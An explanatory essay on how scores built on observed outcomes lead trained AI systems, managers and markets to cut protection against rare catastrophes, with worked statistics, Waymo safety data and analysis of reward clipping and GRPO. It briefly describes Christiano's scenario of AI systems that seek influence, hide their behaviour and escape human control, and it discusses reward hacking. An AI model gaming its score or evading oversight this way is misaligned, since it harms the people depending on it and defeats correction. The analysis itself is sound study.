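# Why optimizers scored on observed outcomes undervalue the prevention of rare catastrophes

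## Why prevented disasters do not show in a score

Managers, and engineers who train AI systems, commonly judge a decision-maker by a quantity they can record, such as profit or the number of complaints, and reward whatever improves it. This method undervalues preventing disasters, because a disaster that did not happen does not appear in the record. Flood walls, backup power and vaccination programmes cost money every year, and in most years they bring no visible return. A decision-maker scored this way therefore has a reason to cut such spending, even when it is worth far more than it costs.

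An *optimizer* is anything that people adjust, or that competition selects, to raise a score, such as a trained AI system, a manager with a target, a firm in a market or a government that faces voters. An *observed outcome* is a result that occurred and that somebody recorded. *Protective investment* is spending or effort whose main benefit is to make a rare catastrophe less likely or smaller. Its *counterfactual benefit* is the harm that would have occurred without it. Nobody observes this harm, so at best people estimate it from a model or from a comparable place that lacked the protection.

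### The standby generators

Suppose an AI system runs a network of pumps that keeps a low-lying district dry. The owner scores the system on the network's yearly surplus and lets it decide what to spend. The budget includes standby generators, which cost $1 million a year to keep ready. In any year, there is a 1 in 200 chance of a long blackout. The generators would keep the pumps running and prevent any loss. Without them, the pumps would stop and the district would flood, at a loss of $1 billion.

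The expected benefit of the generators is one two-hundredth of $1 billion, or $5 million a year, against a cost of $1 million. An owner who knew these figures would keep them. The score, however, depends on what happens in a given year. Measured against a year with no generators and no blackout, the surplus changes like this:

| | Generators kept | Generators cut |
|---|---|---|
| No long blackout (199 years in 200) | −$1 million | no change |
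| Long blackout (1 year in 200) | −$1 million | −$1,000 million |

Averaged over many years, the generators cost $1 million a year and their absence costs $5 million, so yearly surplus would rank the two choices correctly given enough unprotected years. But in 199 years out of 200, a system that has cut the generators scores $1 million more than one that has kept them. The protected network's column shows the same surplus in ordinary and blackout years, although the generators' counterfactual benefit is zero in an ordinary year, when they stand idle, and $1 billion in a blackout year.

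### Rarity, censoring and capped losses

Three separate causes keep the benefit of protection out of the score, and they do not respond to the same remedies.

One reason is that the catastrophe is rare. Most managers could spend a career at an unprotected pumping network and retire without having seen a flood. A *quiet period* is a stretch of the record in which the catastrophe did not occur, whether or not any protection was in place. Throughout a quiet period, the operator who took the risk has the better figures. Meyer (2012), in *Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes*, describes protective investment as counter-reinforcing for this reason. A resident who cancels flood insurance to save money will probably get through that year and the next without a flood, while a town that builds levees may wait years for any tangible return. This problem can at least be solved in principle,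 because a longer record, or the pooled records of many similar networks, would eventually contain some floods.

More data from a protected network would not help, because working protection prevents the losses that would have shown its value. This is *censoring by protection*. A thousand years of accounts from the network with generators would contain a thousand entries of minus $1 million, and the five or so long blackouts in that time would not affect the surplus. Meyer suggests that where people are poor at imagining what would otherwise have happened, protective investments may become "self-extinguishing", because the better they work, the harder it is to remember why anyone wanted them. Only a comparison with an unprotected network or period could reveal the missing losses.

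The remaining cause is that a score may count only part of the loss. Suppose that the company which owns the network is worth $50 million and would go bankrupt in a flood, leaving residents and the state to bear the other $950 million. The company can lose at most $50 million, so the generators save it an expected $250,000 a year but cost it $1 million a year. An optimizer scored on the company's account would cut the generators even if it knew the odds perfectly. It would keep them only if the loss counted in the score exceeded $200 million. Managers' losses are similarly capped, since an owner can dismiss them only once, and so are those of an AI system whose training score cannot fall below some floor. Here the owner needs to change who bears the loss or what the score counts, because better statistics would not change the optimizer's choice.

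Some catastrophes also remove their victims from the data. If a flood permanently closes every network it hits, the networks still operating will have no such flood in their records, and anyone who learns only from them will conclude that generators are a waste of money. In *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes an extreme case in which many automated systems fail together and people permanently lose control of them. He writes that this outcome "leaves us no opportunity to course-correct afterwards". Even an enormous loss of this kind might never enter a data set that anyone could use to adjust a score.

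### When the blackout comes and the pumps run

Censoring is often incomplete. If the generators keep the pumps running through a long blackout, the grid operator logs the blackout, the generators' meters record the hours they ran, and an engineer can work out roughly what would have happened without them. The evidence exists, although it does not appear in the yearly surplus. If the owner had instead paid for a second power line and the blackouts had stopped, there would be no event to log, and nobody could tell when the line had prevented a loss.

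Meyer builds this difference into a small model that he calls the storm shutter game. At the start of each season a householder decides whether to fit shutters, which cost less than the damage they would prevent. A storm strikes with probability *p* in any year, high enough to make shutters worth fitting every time. The householder does not calculate, and learns by trial and error. The probability of fitting shutters in year *t* is

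*P*ₜ = α*P*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)*x*ₜ₋₁

where α, between 0 and 1, is the force of habit, and *x* is how strongly the previous year's experience favoured shutters. After a storm *x* equals 1, whether the house suffered damage or the shutters held. After a year without a storm *x* equals *d*, the weight that the householder gives to a loss that was only imagined. The chance of fitting shutters jumps after each storm and then decays, and its long-run average is *p* + (1 − *p*)*d*. (Meyer prints the two weights the other way round, but this is what his equations imply.) With his illustrative values, 0.2 for both *p* and *d*, the householder fits shutters only 36% of the time.

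The same formula gives a starker result for the generators, because with *p* at 1 in 200 the visible triggers contribute almost nothing. An owner who gave imagined losses no weight would pay for generators in about one year in 200. To pay in nine years out of ten, an owner needs a *d* of about 0.9. Whether a decision-maker pays for protection against rare events therefore depends almost entirely on how much weight they give to things that did not happen.

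The model's assumption that shutters get full credit for withstanding a storm is also generous. Participants in Meyer's first experiment, on hurricane preparation, did not credit their protection this way. After suffering no loss, they cut their next investment by the same amount whether their protection had worked or no threat had reached them. A visible trigger seems useful only if somebody deliberately counts it.

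Successful vaccination removes the cases that would show people why it is needed. Munshi (2020), in *The prevention paradox*, cites the public health researcher Darrell Hudson, who points out that most people have never met anyone with polio, smallpox or rubella, and that once new cases stop, people begin to ask why they need the vaccine. The question is fair, and a count of cases cannot answer it. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Prevention* compares polio and smallpox after both had become very rare. Ending polio immunization would almost surely have brought the disease back, but it was right to stop vaccinating against smallpox because the vaccine's complications were no longer worth accepting. Since the case counts were similar, the right decision depended on knowing how each disease would behave if vaccination ended.

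### Two meanings of "prevention paradox"

Writers often use the phrase "prevention paradox" for two different things. It goes back to the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose and his 1981 paper on lessons from heart disease, *Strategy of prevention*. Rose's paradox is that a measure which greatly helps a population may offer very little to each person who takes part. This happens because the many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than the few at high risk, so effective prevention has to involve many people who would have stayed well anyway. Seat belts are a familiar example. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* notes that taking part can therefore feel unrewarding, and that public support may be weak as a result.

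The pumping network also illustrates this. If 500,000 people live in the district and share both the cost and the loss equally, each pays $2 a year to avoid a 1 in 200 chance of losing $2,000. This is an excellent bargain, but many residents would not bother to attend a meeting about it. Their indifference doesn't depend on missing evidence, since every resident could know the true odds and still not care.

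In its popular sense, the phrase means that a preventive measure's success makes it look needless. Some writers call this the preparedness paradox. The usage spread during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the German virologist Christian Drosten adopted it. In an interview with The Guardian, reported by the health news site CodeBlue in April 2020, Drosten said that early testing had helped to stop the epidemic in Germany and leave its intensive care units half empty, and that people were now "claiming we overreacted". He complained that they looked only at their own hospitals and ignored New York and Spain. He was in effect comparing Germany with less protected places, which is reasonable, though New York differed from Germany in more than its response to the virus. In *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argued that people would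 learn less from the pandemic if it was contained well.

People complained that prevention goes unrewarded before the pandemic. In *The paradox of prevention*, Chapman (2001) noted that his clinical colleagues received gifts and letters of thanks, whereas nobody thanks a road safety committee for an injury that did not happen. In management, Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, traced the failure of most efforts to introduce better working methods more to their economic, social and psychological setting than to the methods themselves. Gratitude and promotion are also scores, and people usually award them for outcomes they have seen.

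A score built on observed outcomes is subject to the popular version of the prevention paradox, not Rose's. Rose's version would remain even with perfect information, and the usual answer to it is to pay for the measure collectively. Readers have to check which version a writer means, since *Synergising Public Health Concepts with the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction*, a glossary for disaster planners, uses Rose's even though the popular one would fit the field just as naturally.

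### The dispute over correction

The owner wants a well-run network and a dry district, and uses yearly surplus as a proxy for both. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An easygoing manager who inherited the generators might leave them alone for decades, but an optimizer that searches every line of the budget for savings will find them. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between what is measured and what is wanted, because it lets people try a huge number of strategies against any goal they can measure over a short time. One of his examples is the difference between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime.

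One natural objection is that people fix bad proxies. If the system had saved money by skipping routine maintenance, pumps would have failed within months, and the owner would have added a penalty for broken pumps or retrained the system. Much ordinary engineering depends on this *continual correction*, the repeated repair of a score or a system as its failures are discovered. Christiano accepts that it will work for a while. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether his scenario, in which proxies are optimized until they stop being useful, is likely enough to worry about, but it does not claim that any of its objections is decisive.

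The reply is that this kind of correction works only on failures that someone can see. Christiano gives several reasons to expect it to falter, including that the systems may become too complex for people to repair by direct reasoning. The reason most relevant to the generators is that a society good at fixing small failures may get no medium-sized warnings before a large one. This is an indirect form of censoring by protection, because successful repairs remove the evidence for more thorough ones. Some of his argument rests on forecasts about AI systems that seek influence and hide their behaviour, but the problem remains even if a sceptic rejects those forecasts. The system that cut the generators hid nothing, and the saving is in the accounts, but the owner has seen no failure that would prompt a correction. An engineer could still object in advance on the basis of a calculation, without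 a flood to point to, so the reply applies only to owners who wait for a mistake to appear in the record. How much it should trouble them depends on whether a few bad decisions can do serious damage before retraining (Christiano's low-stakes condition is the assumption that they cannot) and on how many years of accounts it would take for the mistake to appear.

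## Work out how long a record is needed

The time it would take for the owner's mistake to appear depends on the yearly chance of a long blackout, *p*, and on the number of years, *n*, in which a blackout could have done visible damage. If one year's luck has no bearing on the next, the chance of getting through all *n* years without a blackout is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1 in 200, a network without generators has a 95% chance of going ten years without a flood, a 78% chance of going fifty and a 61% chance of going a hundred. An owner who cuts the generators and checks the accounts a decade later will almost always find no flood losses. A record must cover about 598 unprotected years to have a 95% chance of including at least one flood.

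No owner would choose to run this experiment, because finding out whether the generators are worth having would cost about five times as much as keeping them. Over 598 years, an unprotected network can expect about three floods, costing $3 billion, whereas the generators would cost $598 million.

### The rule of three

The formula also shows which risks are compatible with a quiet record. Suppose that *n* unprotected years have passed without a flood. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the yearly risk at which a record this quiet would occur only 1 time in 20. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians use the name "rule of three" for the general result that if no events occur in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on the chance per trial is about 3/*n*.

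After 600 years without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the annual risk is 1 in 200. After ten years it is 30% (26% if one solves the equation exactly), so a quiet decade rules out only risks so large that almost anyone would notice them without the accounts.

A record justifies cutting the generators only if it puts the risk below the *break-even probability*, the yearly chance of catastrophe above which a protection is worth its cost. Here that is $1 million divided by $1 billion, or 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the risk would fall that low only after about 3,000 unprotected years without a catastrophe.

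Anyone who has to judge whether a record could show the benefit of a protection can work through these steps before looking at the results:

1. Name the event that the protection guards against, and check that the record would show it. For the generators this means using the grid operator's log, not the yearly surplus.
2. Count the trials in which the event could have shown up. Leave out protected years, unless somebody logged the event anyway.
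3. Work out the break-even probability, and use (1 − *p*)ⁿ to find the chance of a quiet record at that level of risk. For the generators and a ten-year record it is 99%. If this chance is well above 5%, a quiet record is no reason to cut.
4. Decide in advance how many events the record may contain and still count as a pass.

The last step is to decide, before the test starts, how many events to allow. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, sets the distance for a test drive with no hazardous events at −ln(α) divided by the highest acceptable rate of such events, where α is the tolerated chance of passing an unsafe vehicle. With α at 5%, this is the rule of three. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that a tester who sees an event cannot extend the drive under the same test, because each extension gives an unsafe vehicle another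 chance to pass. To allow for one event, the tester has to plan from the start a drive long enough that the highest acceptable rate would produce 4.7 events on average, or 6.3 to allow for two.

A trial can be a simulated episode instead of a year. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it still fell about once in every 110,000 episodes. A tester who picked starting positions at random would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the training took. Methods that search for difficult starting positions can reduce this number considerably.

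### What a careful learner concludes

Someone who learns from observation will not necessarily undervalue the generators. Suppose the owner does not know whether the yearly risk is 1 in 200 or 1 in 2,000, and considers the two equally likely. The generators' expected benefit is $5 million a year in the first case and $500,000 in the second, so the owner should value them at $2.75 million a year.

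Suppose that ten years pass with no generators and no blackout. The owner can use Bayes' rule to update the odds, multiplying them by the ratio of the chances of seeing this under each hypothesis. A quiet decade has a 99.5% chance if the risk is 1 in 2,000 and a 95.1% chance if it is 1 in 200, a ratio of 1.046. The probability of the higher risk therefore falls from 50% to 48.9%, and the expected benefit falls to about $2.70 million. This is still far above the $1 million cost, and it would take 461 quiet years to bring the benefit below that. A single flood would multiply the odds of the higher risk by ten and raise the expected benefit to about $4.6 million. Ten years of surplus figures from a protected network would not change the odds.

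The careful learner keeps the generators mainly because of the starting odds. An owner who started at nine to one in favour of the lower risk would value the generators at $950,000 a year and cut them immediately. Ten quiet years could not settle the disagreement between these two owners, but an engineer's study of the power grid might.

A careless learner takes the observed frequency as the risk. Its estimate is zero in 95% of decades and at least twenty times too high (1 in 10 or more) in the rest. The estimate is correct on average over all possible decades, but that is little help to an owner who sees only one.

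Rewarding managers by results repeats the careless learner's error, even if everyone involved reasons well. Suppose two managers run identical networks for ten years, one of them cuts the generators, and the owner promotes whoever has the higher total surplus. The manager who cut the generators finishes $10 million ahead 95% of the time. The owner may value the generators at $2.70 million a year, but that doesn't affect who gets promoted. Adding candidates doesn't solve the problem, since the best record is likely to belong to someone who took the risk and was lucky.

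This argument doesn't apply to a manager who knows the odds, wants the highest average surplus and would bear the whole billion-dollar loss. That manager would keep the generators even if paid entirely by results. The undervaluation appears when selection depends directly on realized results over a short record, as when an owner promotes the manager with the best results or a training process reinforces whatever has just scored well. An owner who uses the record to form an estimate, then pays according to that estimate, avoids the problem.

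### When pooling many sites helps

Observing fifty unprotected networks for a decade gives 500 network-years of records. If the networks flood independently, the chance that none of them floods in that time is only 8%, and after twelve years it is about 5%. Networks with different risks can also be combined, by multiplying their individual chances of not flooding.

Jones, Tong and colleagues use this calculation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to explain why developers can miss rare failures in language models. A safety test typically contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use answer billions a day. If a model gets through 1,000 queries without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a billion queries would produce three million failures. Public use can reveal failures too rare to appear in the test,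 but only after they have happened to somebody.

Pooling works only to the extent that the sites fail separately. The number of separate power grids matters far more to the fifty networks than the number of networks:

| Arrangement of fifty unprotected networks | Chance of no flood in ten years |
|---|---|
| Each on its own grid | 8% |
| Ten on each of five grids | 78% |
| All on one grid | 95% |

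Every row averages 2.5 floods. On a single grid, however, all the floods come at once, so most decades have none and a few have fifty, with a loss of $50 billion. A regulator who saw fifty clean records from that grid might count them as 500 years of evidence when they amount to ten. Shared software or a shared supplier can link sites in the same way.

Pooling over time has a similar weakness. If the grid operator closes its reserve power stations, the old quiet years come from a grid that no longer exists, and adding them to the new ones makes the record longer but no more informative. Justifying the pooling requires an argument that the old and new conditions are alike in the ways that matter, and this argument cannot come from the record itself.

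Pooling cannot help when the first event would be global, as in Christiano's scenario. Anyone still able to check the record would find no catastrophe in it whether the yearly risk was 1 in 20 or 1 in 20,000, so it isn't evidence for either figure over the other.

### The driverless-car record

Road deaths are rare enough per mile to raise the same problem for the developers of driverless cars, who have spent more than a decade building up a record. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far such cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It solves *C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ for the number of miles, *n*, where *R* is the chance of completing a mile without a death and *C* is the desired confidence. For 95% confidence, the cars would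 have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had by then covered about 1.3 million miles.

More precise estimates would take much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. The pumping network would need some 19,000 unprotected years to reach the same precision. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the same hundred cars would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

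The pool of miles has since grown much larger. When Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, the safety engineer Philip Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need some 300 million miles without a death, or about twenty years at that pace. Waymo's safety page now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from a little over 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026). At that rate of about 50 million miles a quarter, the company could drive 300 million miles in eighteen months. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about proof before release still holds, because Waymo gathered these miles on public roads, mostly by running a commercial service, and so exposed other people to the risk while measuring it.

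The total is now just short of their 275 million, but those miles included fatal crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes a January 2025 collision in San Francisco that involved an empty Waymo and killed one person, and the death of a motorcyclist in Arizona later that year. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, the motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and was then hit by another car. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a third death, in Dallas in August, which was after the June cut-off and outside the five areas that Waymo counts. Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in any of the three, but the usual comparison with human drivers includes crashes regardless of fault.

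If those two were the only fatal crashes in the 271.3 million miles, the observed rate is 0.74 per 100 million miles, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 2.7. The rate for human drivers is well inside this range. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, and between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. The comparison is rough because the national figure counts deaths rather than crashes and includes rural roads and freeways, but a better benchmark would not narrow the interval much. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test fatal crashes separately.

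The required distance also depends on the benchmark. Against the 2022 rate, 224 million miles without a death would have been enough, so 271.3 million miles without one would have passed against that rate but narrowly failed against the 2013 rate. A tester who decided beforehand to allow two fatal crashes would need about 580 million miles at the 2013 rate, which Waymo could reach in roughly another year and a half. If Waymo's true rate were 80% below the human rate, it would have about an 87% chance of passing that test. Large improvements can be detected in far fewer miles than the 11 billion that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a 20% improvement.

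The evidence is already strong for less rare outcomes. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, against a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Deaths may well have fallen by a similar proportion, but inferring this assumes that a serious crash is as likely to be fatal when Waymo is driving as when a human is. The two fatal crashes seem to meet Waymo's definition of a serious crash, which would make them two of the three, but three crashes are too few to test the assumption.

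Small counts also make comparisons unreliable. In July 2026 the newsletter Changing Lanes examined a report claiming that Waymo's rate of serious or fatal crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. One crash made up a third of the statistical evidence, and without it the ratio would have been about 1.

Even the number of miles can be uncertain. The Los Angeles Times found that reported Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but the company had also put more cars on the road, so the count means little without the distance driven. American companies must report their crashes but not their miles, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance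 pricing, had to estimate the distance from totals that Waymo published voluntarily. Its plausible range of 100 to 130 million miles gave a crash rate between 4.8 and 6.3 per million miles.

Waymo's comparison pools every version of its software, leaves out freeways and covers cities with hardly any snow. Pooling versions is common in vehicle safety research, and splitting them up would leave too few miles for each, but a new version could behave differently. The omission of freeways has already mattered. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites, although *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* found no Waymo crash connected with freeway construction there in the federal data. California later banned the company's cars from freeways unless they had a human driver, calling them an immediate danger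 to public safety. According to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, cars near San Francisco had driven into work zones and tried to get around a police roadblock. The regulator could not have predicted how often that would happen from hundreds of millions of miles on city streets.

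## Predict which protections will be cut

An owner can predict which protections are at risk without a long record by working out what would lead an optimizer to cut them. The optimizer may learn from its own experience, which usually includes no catastrophe. Someone may choose it over its rivals because of its good results. Or it may know the odds exactly and still cut a protection because most of the loss would fall on others.

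### Learning by trial and error

The long-run average in Meyer's storm shutter game, *p* + (1 − *p*)*d*, follows from his learning rule in two steps. Call the average *M*. Averaging both sides of the rule gives

*M* = α*M* + (1 − α)[*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*]

Subtracting α*M* from both sides and dividing by 1 − α gives the result. It does not depend on α, the strength of habit, so householders with strong and weak habits fit shutters equally often in the long run.

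Habit does affect the swings. With α at 0.6, as in Meyer's simulation, a storm raises a householder's chance from 36%, the average in his example, to 62%. The next three quiet years lower it to 45%, 35% and 29%. Storms come five years apart on average, so most of the effect has usually worn off before the next one.

Long blackouts come about 200 years apart. With the same α and no weight on imagined losses, a long blackout raises the owner's chance of paying for generators from almost nothing to 40%, but the chance falls below 1% again within eight years. A higher α makes the effect last longer but also makes it smaller. For half the effect to last 200 years, α would have to be about 0.9965, and a blackout would then raise the chance by only about a third of a percentage point. Either way, the owner pays for generators in an average of one year in 200.

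Meyer also simulates a more hopeful version, in which the weight on imagined losses grows as the householder suffers real ones, and the householder gradually comes to fit shutters every year. (The formula he prints divides by the number of years elapsed, which would make the weight shrink, so the result must come from some other rule.) Even if this version is right about storms, it is little help to the owner of the pumps, who would have to live through several floods to build up the weight.

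### Training on simulated years

Many AI systems learn by *policy-gradient* training, a more careful kind of trial and error. The system tries its options many times, and each update makes an option more likely in proportion to how much better than average it scored. The basic estimator, which Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, is unbiased. This means that the update, averaged over all the batches of trials that might have come up, points towards the option with the higher expected score.

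Suppose the system controlling the pumps trains on batches of 200 simulated years, 100 with generators and 100 without. In 61% of batches there is no flood, and cutting the generators looks better by $1 million a year. In the other 39% there are 1.27 floods on average, and cutting looks worse by $11.7 million a year. The average over all batches is $4 million a year in favour of the generators, which is their net benefit. Most updates wrongly favour cutting the generators, but the average is correct because the less common updates in favour of keeping them are much larger.

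A long training run therefore solves this version of the problem. A thousand batches would contain about 500 floods, and the system would learn to keep the generators. Training fails if the run is too short for how rare the disaster is. If the blackout came once in a million years, a run of ten thousand batches would have a 37% chance of missing it. And no amount of training will help if the simulator contains no long blackouts.

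A run of quiet batches early on can also do lasting harm. In the simplest version of the method, the average correction is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance that the system keeps the generators. When *q* is 1%, the average correction towards keeping them is about 25 times weaker than when *q* is 50%, and it is zero when *q* is zero.

### Clipped and rescaled losses

The average update is right only if the flood enters the score at its full size. Engineers have good reason to shrink it, because very large rewards and losses make training unstable. The best-known early remedy was to clip them. DQN, DeepMind's system for learning to play Atari games, limited every reward to between −1 and 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points but DQN counted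 it as 1. Such clipping makes a system maximize how often it is rewarded instead of how much. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says this can work well when frequency is a good stand-in for the real goal, but can produce worse behaviour when it isn't.

Frequency is a poor measure of the generators' value. If the designer caps losses at $10 million, a flood that happens once in 200 years counts as an expected loss of $50,000 a year, while the generators cost $1 million a year. Cutting them therefore improves the system's score, and further training makes the system more certain that it should cut them. It would keep the generators only if the designer set the cap above $200 million.

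Checking how often a clip applies can miss its effect. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards AI agents for progress on multi-step tasks and clips the penalty for any one setback at 0.3. The clip applies to only 0.4% to 5.2% of turns. Yet an agent that breaks an early step and then repairs it can gain 0.3 without making any progress, because the penalty is clipped while the repairs earn full credit over several steps. The flood clip would apply in only 0.5% of unprotected years, but those are the only years that matter to the decision.

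*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also recommends bounded rewards, in this case for training language models on human preferences. They are meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without giving better answers. The method passes the reward through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and is steepest near the score of a reference answer. On one benchmark, the model trained on raw rewards won 0.1% of comparisons with the model it started from, and the model trained on bounded rewards won 70.8%. That improvement gives designers a strong reason to bound rewards. But on this curve an answer five points below the reference scores 0.007 and an answer a thousand points below it scores 0, so the training hardly favours a bad answer over a catastrophic one.

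Fu and colleagues also found that a plain ceiling on high rewards reduced reward hacking, so a designer may be able to compromise by capping gains and leaving losses at full size. A billion-dollar loss might still bring back the instability. Another option is to simulate blackouts more often than they really occur and count each one for less. If a blackout happens every second simulated year and each one counts as $10 million, the expected charge is back to $5 million a year, and clipping at $10 million doesn't reduce it. The designer has to know the true frequency to choose the weight.

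Some training methods limit how much a large loss counts, even without an explicit clip. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular way to train language models, takes a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that in a group of *G* attempts, the size of the result can't exceed √(*G* − 1), however extreme the reward. In a group of 200 simulated years, the limit is 14.1, whether a flood in one of those years costs a billion dollars or a trillion.

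Dividing by the standard deviation makes the average update favour cutting the generators, even though the score includes the full cost of the flood. In a quiet group, the $1 million saving is the only difference between the years, so each year without generators gets +1 and each year with them gets −1. In a group with one flood, the flooded year gets −14.1 and every other year gets a value near zero. Added up over the group, the signal to cut the generators in a quiet group is about 16 times as strong as the signal to keep them from a single flood, and quiet groups are twice as common.

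This reversal depends on the surplus being otherwise steady. If its ordinary year-to-year standard deviation were more than about $11 million, the quiet groups would have less influence and the average update would favour the generators again. An engineer can check this before training starts, but documentation that calls a method's gradient unbiased is not enough evidence. *C-GRPO* (2026), a variant of GRPO, calls its gradient unbiased because it draws fresh samples at every step, but it also divides by the batch's standard deviation, so the gradient cannot be unbiased for the expected score in dollars.

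Li and colleagues treat an extreme reward as a probable error that obscures useful differences among the other attempts, and their remedy limits its influence further. This is sensible if the reward is corrupt, but a method that uses only the reward values cannot distinguish a corrupt reward from an accurate one caused by a real flood.

Changing the group size is not a simple fix either. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive the chance that a group produces an update while containing no example of some rare outcome. Their rare outcomes are unusual correct answers, but the formula carries over to floods. For a system that keeps the generators half the time, it gives:

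| Simulated years in the group | Chance of an update that compares both choices without a flood |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 8 | 97% |
| 200 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 8% |

Very small groups often contain only one of the two choices, and the system learns nothing if all the rewards are identical. Very large groups usually contain a flood. A group of eight, which Plyusov and colleagues use in many of their experiments, is close to the worst choice for this purpose. When failures are rare but do occur, the corrections are sparse and may be unstable, as *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) notes of language models that have become almost always right.

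### Selection among rivals

An industry can lose its generators even if nobody in it learns anything. Suppose 100 networks are on separate power grids, 50 with generators and 50 without. After ten years, about 48 of the 50 networks without generators have had no flood, and each is $10 million ahead of every network that kept its generators. The two or so that flooded rank last.

Suppose investors copy the top half and close the rest. The top 50 are the 48 unprotected networks that avoided a flood and two protected ones, so the next decade begins with 96 unprotected networks and four protected. About 91 of the 96 avoid a flood that decade, and the top half no longer includes any network with generators. From then on, the industry saves $1 billion on generators but can expect five floods a decade, at a total cost of $5 billion.

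The pressure is just as strong when only one network cuts its generators. That network has a 95% chance of finishing the decade first, and if investors keep copying the top half, its imitators nearly double each round and would take over after about seven rounds. With yearly reviews, that would take about seven years instead of seventy. More frequent reviews therefore speed up the loss of protection, and each review is less likely to cover a flood.

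Developers can also train AI systems by selection, trying many candidates and keeping the best. In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, Ecoffet and André (2021) found that the rarity of important events hurt policy-gradient methods but did not affect this kind of search in their tasks. Their rare events were rewards, however, which make a candidate stand out when it earns them. A candidate that risks a rare loss looks best whenever the loss doesn't occur.

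Weak selection can have the opposite effect. Suppose a flood closes a network for good and the surviving networks grow by reinvesting what they save. Unprotected networks then lose 0.5% of their number each year to floods. If the $1 million they save by skipping protection lets them expand by less than that, the protected networks slowly replace them. The danger comes from contests that a small lead can decide, such as a promotion or a ranking where only the top half survives.

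### Cutting with full knowledge

A company that can go bankrupt has a reason to cut the generators even if it knows the odds. That would remain true if its worth doubled from $50 million to $100 million, because its expected loss would be only $0.5 million a year. Its break-even probability would then be 1 in 100, against 1 in 1,000 for the district as a whole. If the actual risk is between those two figures, as 1 in 200 is, it is rational for the company to run it, even though the district should pay to avoid it.

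Sharing a loss has the same effect as capping it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarizes a 1982 result by the economist Bengt Holmström. If people share what they produce together and nobody can observe individual effort, each works only as hard as their own share justifies. Suppose six districts would divide a flood loss equally, and generators costing $1 million a year would save each district about $0.83 million a year. No district would pay for the generators alone, though together the districts would gain $4 million a year. Holmström showed that when the shares must add up to exactly what the group produces, dividing them differently does not generally solve this problem. Somebody has to monitor effort, impose penalties or hold a stake in the whole result.

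A manager's own incentives can be even more lopsided. Suppose she receives 1% of the surplus as a bonus and would lose a job worth $1 million to her if the district flooded. Cutting the generators earns her $10,000 a year and costs her an expected $5,000. On a fixed salary she would keep them, because cutting them would earn her nothing and still put her job at risk. The bonus leads her to cut them, even though the owner introduced it to make her care about the network.

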